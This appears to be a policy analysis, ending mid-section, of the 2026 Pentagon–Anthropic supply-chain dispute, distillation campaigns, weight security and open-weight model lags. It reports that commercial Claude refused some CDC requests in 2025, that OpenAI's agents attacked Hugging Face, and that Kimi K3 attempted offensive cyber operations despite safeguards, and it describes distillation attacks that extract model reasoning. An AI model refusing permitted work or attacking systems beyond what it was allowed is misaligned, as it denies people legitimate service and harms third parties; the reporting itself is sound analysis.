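American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic gave them looser terms than the public. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

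The bans were only terms in a contract. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon could have tested the claim about reliability, but the claim about surveillance was a judgement that Congress had left a gap in the law, which a supplier has less standing to fill.

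On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

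Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei comments on a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

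Other developers were more accommodating. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Since Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, OpenAI presumably accepted the clause in some form. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later published. OpenAI's willingness to make a deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

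### The effect of exclusion

Agencies acted on Trump's post immediately. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block Anthropic's tools on its network. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

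Exclusion therefore pressures a developer mostly through other companies, which do not want to lose their own government business. It did not change Anthropic's position on the two bans.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote section 3252 of the defence procurement code in 2010 because it feared that global production of computer equipment exposed the Pentagon to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second statute, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used.

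| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious addition of unwanted functions, other subversion of a system | Sabotage, unwanted functions, extraction of data, other manipulation |
| Duties of officials | Consult procurement staff, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, notify Congress | Notify the company and let it respond, and consider milder measures |
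| Reach | Equipment and services for national security systems | Pentagon contracts, including the work of subcontractors |
| Anthropic's designation in November 2026 | Blocked by a federal court | In effect |

Section 3252 does not let the defence secretary exclude a company from other agencies, and neither it nor section 4713 lets him forbid contractors to deal with that company in their private business. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth therefore claimed much more power than section 3252 gave him. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), section 4713 requires a contractor to remove Anthropic's products from its Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

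### The rulings in California

On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the two social media announcements, and in Washington over the section 4713 designation. Lin ruled first, on 26 March, and suspended the measures challenged in San Francisco (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she did so because Anthropic was likely to show that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its statutory powers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She called the punishment of Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment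 retaliation".

Michael said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The section 4713 designation was indeed outside the case before Judge Lin.

On 27 August Lin turned her provisional findings into a final judgment. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

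The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and would have assessed the same risk if the company had kept quiet. The timing does not show whether it reacted to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, because both came in the same statement. Lin had better evidence in the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. Michael wrote in it that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth likewise attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The memorandum partly supports both explanations, but the government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

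Lin also rejected the security argument. Michael had warned of backdoors and of interference during a war. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to an installed model, and conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also admitted making procedural errors, and it had not explained what milder measures it had considered. Anthropic lost only a claim about the separation of powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

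### The rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential and on 8 April refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon buys AI during the war with Iran, which the United States had attacked at the end of February.

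On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person" and requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and contractually authorised.

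The majority also held that the Pentagon's failure to give notice was harmless, because a reply from Anthropic would not have changed the decision. It found no retaliation and attributed the designation to the refused contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

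The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot change an installed model, as Lin found, but it can train refusals into a model before delivery, which worried Katsas. Such refusals had already caused some trouble in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, the Pentagon tests every new model before approving it for use, and can reject one that refuses necessary work, like any other unsuitable product. A refusal resembles sabotage only if testing fails to reveal it, and Lin found nothing in the government's documents to explain why testing would not be enough.

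Katsas's reading could also apply to the other leading developers, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that a law against hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That may overstate the ruling's reach, because the majority relied on the contract dispute as well as the trained restrictions. A developer that accepts the "all lawful uses" clause gives officials less reason to fear that it will withhold something. But a developer that wants to negotiate over the clause now has to consider that it could lose all its Pentagon business if it refuses, including work through other contractors.

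Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

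### NSPM-11's demands on suppliers

While both cases were under way, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, defence and intelligence agencies must make sure, through "contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to do any of the following to a system on which their missions depend:

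- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

To the extent the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can allow exceptions, such as for urgent operations or threat intelligence, for up to a year at a time, but its head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

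The memorandum does not use the phrase "all lawful uses". Lin found that Anthropic had no means of interfering with an installed model, so Claude Gov would already have met the memorandum's technical requirements. An agency could still argue that a contractual ban prevents use. Hosted models are a bigger problem because the provider can cut off access. An agency that takes the rule seriously will want a copy of the weights on government-controlled servers.

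NSPM-11 also criticises earlier dependence on single suppliers and directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. This is probably its most effective provision, because a buyer with three comparable models does not have to coerce any of their developers.

The memorandum leaves decisions about acceptable use to the government. It forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses such assurances as "lip service". A ban on unlawful surveillance also does not address Anthropic's objection that the law permits too much. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Limits in such a directive bind officers, but a defence secretary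 can rewrite them, whereas changing a contract requires the supplier's consent.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. The memorandum does not force any company to sell to the government. A developer that finds the terms unacceptable can stay out of national security work, unless the government uses the Defense Production Act.

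### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The original DPA had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. Title I, the most relevant of the remaining three, lets the president require a company to accept a government order, marked with a priority rating, and fill it before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company that complies is protected from claims by customers whose orders it had to delay.

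The Biden administration used the DPA to obtain information, not products, from AI companies. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Act's power to investigate industry. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they trained the models, how they protected the weights and what safety tests found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reports in 2024 but never completed them. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and no general reporting duty replaced it.

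It is not entirely clear whether the Act's main powers are in force. They expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended most of them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A bill would add five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The stopgap budget law of 2 September extended some other expiring powers to 11 December, but Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) does not list the DPA among them.

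Trump nevertheless invoked the Defense Production Act on 22 October to finance oil projects (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), which suggests Congress had renewed it in some form. This is weaker evidence that Title I was renewed, because the oil projects came under a different part of the Act. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating, though existing ones continue (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*).

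### Whether the Act could force a company to change a model

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches. The answer probably depends on what the government orders:

| Order | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|
| Supply the existing model before serving other customers | Strong, because this is what Title I is for |
| Supply it without the contractual bans | Uncertain |
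| Retrain it so that it no longer refuses certain tasks | Weak |
| Transfer ownership of the weights | Very weak since the requisition power expired |

The uncertainty about contractual bans comes from the Commerce Department's regulations for priority orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, since every customer is subject to one. The government could reply that the phrase refers to commercial terms such as price and credit, and that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the Pentagon. The regulations also let the Commerce Department override the supplier's right to reject an order on this ground, so Anthropic might have had to challenge the regulations or the order in court.

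An order to retrain a model faces more obstacles. Under the same regulations, a supplier can normally reject an order for something it does not supply. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it, so a Claude without refusals would arguably be a new product. The government might answer that Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers and that one more variant is the same kind of work.

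Even if the government won that argument, it would depend on people who might not cooperate. The power to demand priority excludes employment contracts, so officials could give the company orders but not stop its researchers from resigning. Those who stayed could work slowly or badly, and the Pentagon would have trouble telling a half-hearted effort from an honest failure. Anthropic would also claim that the government was compelling it to speak, and the strength of that claim depends on whether training a model counts as expression.

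But retraining may not have been necessary. If the two bans were only contract terms, an order to supply Claude without them would have given the Pentagon the legal permission it wanted. It would have needed a retrained model only if Claude itself refused the work.

Lin thought the threat to use the DPA undermined the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. A military can need a product and distrust the company that makes it, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But if Hegseth really believed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, it would have been strange to force the company to supply Claude.

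### Whether a contractor may set conditions

The Pentagon's best argument, made by Palmer Luckey, is that elected leaders should decide how the military operates. This argument does not depend on distrust of Anthropic. Conditions on use also cause practical problems. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, under a system of exceptions, someone at the company has to make a decision that may be urgent. And if every supplier had its own list of bans, commanders would have to keep track of which model they could use for what.

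Anthropic's best argument is that a seller is usually free to decline business, for moral reasons or because it thinks its product will fail. Anthropic also knows more than the buyer about how Claude behaves in unusual situations. And its refusal doesn't change the government's legal powers, since the Pentagon could still have conducted any lawful surveillance with another company's model or its own.

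These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The principle that contractors may not make military policy is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject a contract with conditions, but not for making a company that supplies the Pentagon with boots stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract.

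The conflict matters in practice when no other supplier has the capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth had called the company a risk. Within days White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. Excluding Anthropic from all federal work would have deprived the government of a model it badly wanted, and the DPA offered no reliable way to obtain it on the government's terms.

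## How capabilities escape control: theft, distillation and published weights

Export licences, pre-release reviews and supply orders all act on the developer, so they work only while nobody else has the capability. Others can get it in three ways. A thief can steal the weights or the methods behind them, a competitor can copy part of the capability from the model's answers, or someone can publish the weights of an equally good model.

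### Theft of weights and methods

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
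| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below level 3, as the investigation concluded, neither can count on stopping even a routine operation by a capable intelligence agency. Nevo and colleagues thought a company would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

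The large size of weight files gives defenders one advantage. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes. A thief could copy that in under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about 28 days if the protected computers could send out only 10 megabits per second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Limits on network traffic also don't protect copies kept elsewhere, and *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

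Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also instructs agencies to secure data centres. It does not bind companies, so it affects private data centres mainly through government contracts and offers of help.

In the best-known criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied to a personal account thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. During the same period he was involved with two technology companies in China. Google had given him access to do his job, so better defences against outsiders would not have stopped him. Prosecution may deter other thieves, but the verdict came almost three years after Ding finished most of the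 copying, too late to contain the leak.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are not contained in one file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. A thief may be able to steal a training method just by glancing at a colleague's screen, and a limit on outgoing data will not catch a one-page email describing it.

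### Secrecy orders and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government impose secrecy on a private inventor. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it, and several thousand orders are in force at any time. An inventor who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation.

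This procedure begins with a patent application, so officials have nothing to examine if a developer keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of filing one. An order also does not stop a foreign laboratory from discovering the same method.

Classification has a different gap, because Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret no matter who works them out. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but a commercial laboratory would find it difficult to operate under one. Staff would need security clearances, which would exclude many foreign researchers, and they could no longer discuss their work with outside scientists. The company would also want to sell the results to millions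 of customers, many of them abroad.

In 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler designed by a group of private inventors. It withdrew both orders within months after public protests. Secrecy works better for material that the government commissions, such as the classified cyber benchmark or versions of a model built for intelligence agencies.

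### How distillation works

A distiller does not need to break into anything, because the developer sends out the answers itself. The usual process has four steps:

1. The distiller chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it.
2. It gives the tasks to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
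4. It trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers.

The teacher can also mark the student's own attempts, and the student learns from the marks. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, distillation is not illegal and can preserve selected skills, but it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

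### The allegations of 2026

American developers object to distillation by competitors who break their terms of service and hide their identities. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A letter to two senators in June accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Euronext (2026). The September total comes from another Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times.

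| Accused developer | Date of Anthropic's claim | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million |
| Several, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | September | Nearly 200 million |

Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a provider that looked at one account at a time would probably see nothing wrong. Anthropic says it found the February campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Resellers made detection harder by mixing the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and one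 reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. During its campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

OpenAI has made similar claims. In February it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

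The US government made the most specific accusation. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had developed the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*).

### What outsiders can confirm

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. This makes the allegations plausible but does not verify the figures for each company.

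The evidence for those figures still comes from the accusers. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it published only totals and a description of its methods, not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports chip controls, and it argues that distillation explains the Chinese progress cited by critics of those controls. Counts of exchanges cannot prove that, because they do not measure how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

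Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, and Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the three companies it names. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

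The ministry also pointed out how little time separated the American and Chinese releases, which is a reasonable objection to Kratsios's claim. Fable 5 was open to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had about 18 days of public access before then. That is enough to collect data for the last stage of training, given how quickly MiniMax allegedly switched targets, but it is hard to believe that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities.

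Two pieces of indirect evidence favour the accusers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks, though many other things could too, such as a lack of suitable training data. Better evidence came in November, when people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. One of them said the safeguards had partly held up Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If these accounts are right, both companies depended on answers from American models, but the sources are anonymous and the report does not show how large the dependence was.

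### What a state can do about distillation

Export law is poorly suited to the problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that current controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and a rule that treated every model answer as an export would raise the same difficulties as the June order. The US government has mostly tried coordination and threats. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum in April, NSTM-4, told agencies and companies to share more information about distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of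 intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The developers' own defences have probably done more. Developers can check customers' identities, ban groups of linked accounts, hide a model's reasoning and share warnings with each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such measures affect Chinese developers in the near term, because answers from other models are most useful for refining an existing model between major releases. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for flagship models, which a developer has to train almost from scratch.

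### How far open models trail closed ones

A state has to act before weights are published, and it can act only against developers within its reach. If foreign developers publish comparable models, any restriction at home works only for a limited time, which researchers have tried to measure.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least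 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

Epoch AI says even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their most capable models. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months by a similar method, so the gap in general capability has not obviously narrowed.

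For cyber capability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full attempt at one network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

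AISI warns that it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is less certain. It did little to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It also says the results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3 provided a first test of that question. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. On average it reached only step 17, close to the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old. It did much worse at writing attacks on the Chrome browser's V8 engine. It never ran its own code on any of 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on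 an average of 20. The estimated lag therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker needs one lucky success, reliable performance or the hardest skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later estimate, from October, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capability.

### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a new cyber capability on 1 January, and the government immediately restricts it to trusted defenders. If open models are four to seven months behind, someone will publish an equally capable one between about 1 May and 1 August. The restriction therefore gives defenders a head start of at most 120 to 210 days, part of which passes before fixes are ready. In the table, the government is assumed to use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for its own access, and defenders are assumed to need another 60 to find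 the most serious flaws and write fixes.

| | Lag of four months | Lag of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Days until an open model catches up | 120 | 210 |
| Government access before defenders get the model | −30 | −30 |
| Finding flaws and writing fixes | −60 | −60 |
| Days left to install the fixes | 30 | 120 |

A large bank could probably install urgent updates within 30 days. Many hospitals and water companies could not.

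The true figure could be higher or lower. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, so a restriction may lengthen the lag for those who depend on distillation. It does not slow those who rely on their own research, and they keep working during the government's review. Theft could eliminate the lag. A restriction also has to last to have much effect, and the June order on Fable 5 ended after 18 days.

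Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Defenders who spend four months quietly finding flaws and then publish all the fixes at once could put anyone who updates slowly at greater risk. Software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and operators would have to install updates within days.

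Most of this work has to start before the restriction. A government would already need to know which software its hospitals and power companies use, who can repair it and who will pay. The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 is meant to do part of this work. If the system is in place, the government can reuse it as the frontier moves, since defenders get another few months with each new capability.

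For other purposes, a lead of four to seven months is much less useful. Replacing encryption across an economy and buying a weapons system designed around a new model both take years. A short lead in automated AI research could still be decisive, but the measured lags come from a period when no model could do such research by itself.

### Open American models

Supporters of open models argue that restricting American weights would leave the market to Chinese ones. Companies like open models because they can run them on their own computers, adapt them and keep customer data in-house. Nobody can withdraw these models either, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access overnight in June. China's Ministry of Commerce cites an appeal by almost 200 American start-ups against being cut off from Chinese open models. If American developers offered equally good open models, those start-ups would not have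 to rely on a rival power's software, and foreign governments would have an alternative too.

David Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue against approval rules in general. He wants "permissionless innovation" with measures aimed at particular risks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

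The security case against publishing weights is that the developer permanently loses control over misuse. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and no one can monitor what happens on a private computer. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast.

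Much of this disagreement disappears when the American model is no more capable than the best open model. Publishing it then gives attackers little they could not already download, and gives American companies a domestic supplier. If the model is ahead of every open one, publishing it ends the restriction period on the first day, for Chinese intelligence agencies and criminals as well as for hospitals. A government could therefore let developers publish models that are no more capable than the best open one, and test more capable models before they are published. It would have to repeat the comparison every few months and for each dangerous capability separately, since a model that is average at programming may still be better than every open model at biology. The secret White House framework does not do this, because it does not cover open-weight models.

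## Screening of investment, takeovers and staff

A foreign state or company can also obtain a capability lawfully by buying shares in the developer, or by buying the whole company and ordering the staff to hand over the weights. A developer can move its team and code to another country, and a foreign employer can offer its best researchers higher salaries. Even a small shareholder with a seat on the board may see research plans that no customer would. To stop any of this, a government needs the power to block a particular deal, or to prevent a particular person from taking a job or leaving the country.

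### A takeover under British law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign purchases, and the president can block them. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 works similarly, but it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones and lists AI among the sectors in which a buyer must notify the government.

Suppose a foreign fund wants 30% of a British company that develops AI to detect cyberattacks.

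1. The fund checks whether it has to notify. The current AI category covers companies that develop AI for cyber security, for advanced robotics, or for identifying or tracking objects, people or events. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026), a buyer must notify if its shares or votes will rise above 25% or 50% or reach 75%, or if it gains the right to pass or block company resolutions. The fund would pass 25%, so it must notify.
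2. It files the details with the government's Investment Security Unit and waits. White & Case's *UK FDI* notes that the parties cannot complete the deal before clearance. If they do, it is legally void.
3. The unit has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. Officials consider what the company's technology could do in the wrong hands, who the buyer is and has ties to, and how much control the shares would give it.
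4. A full assessment takes up to 30 more working days, which the government can extend by 45. Requests for information stop the clock. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* puts the usual total for complex deals at three and a half to four months.
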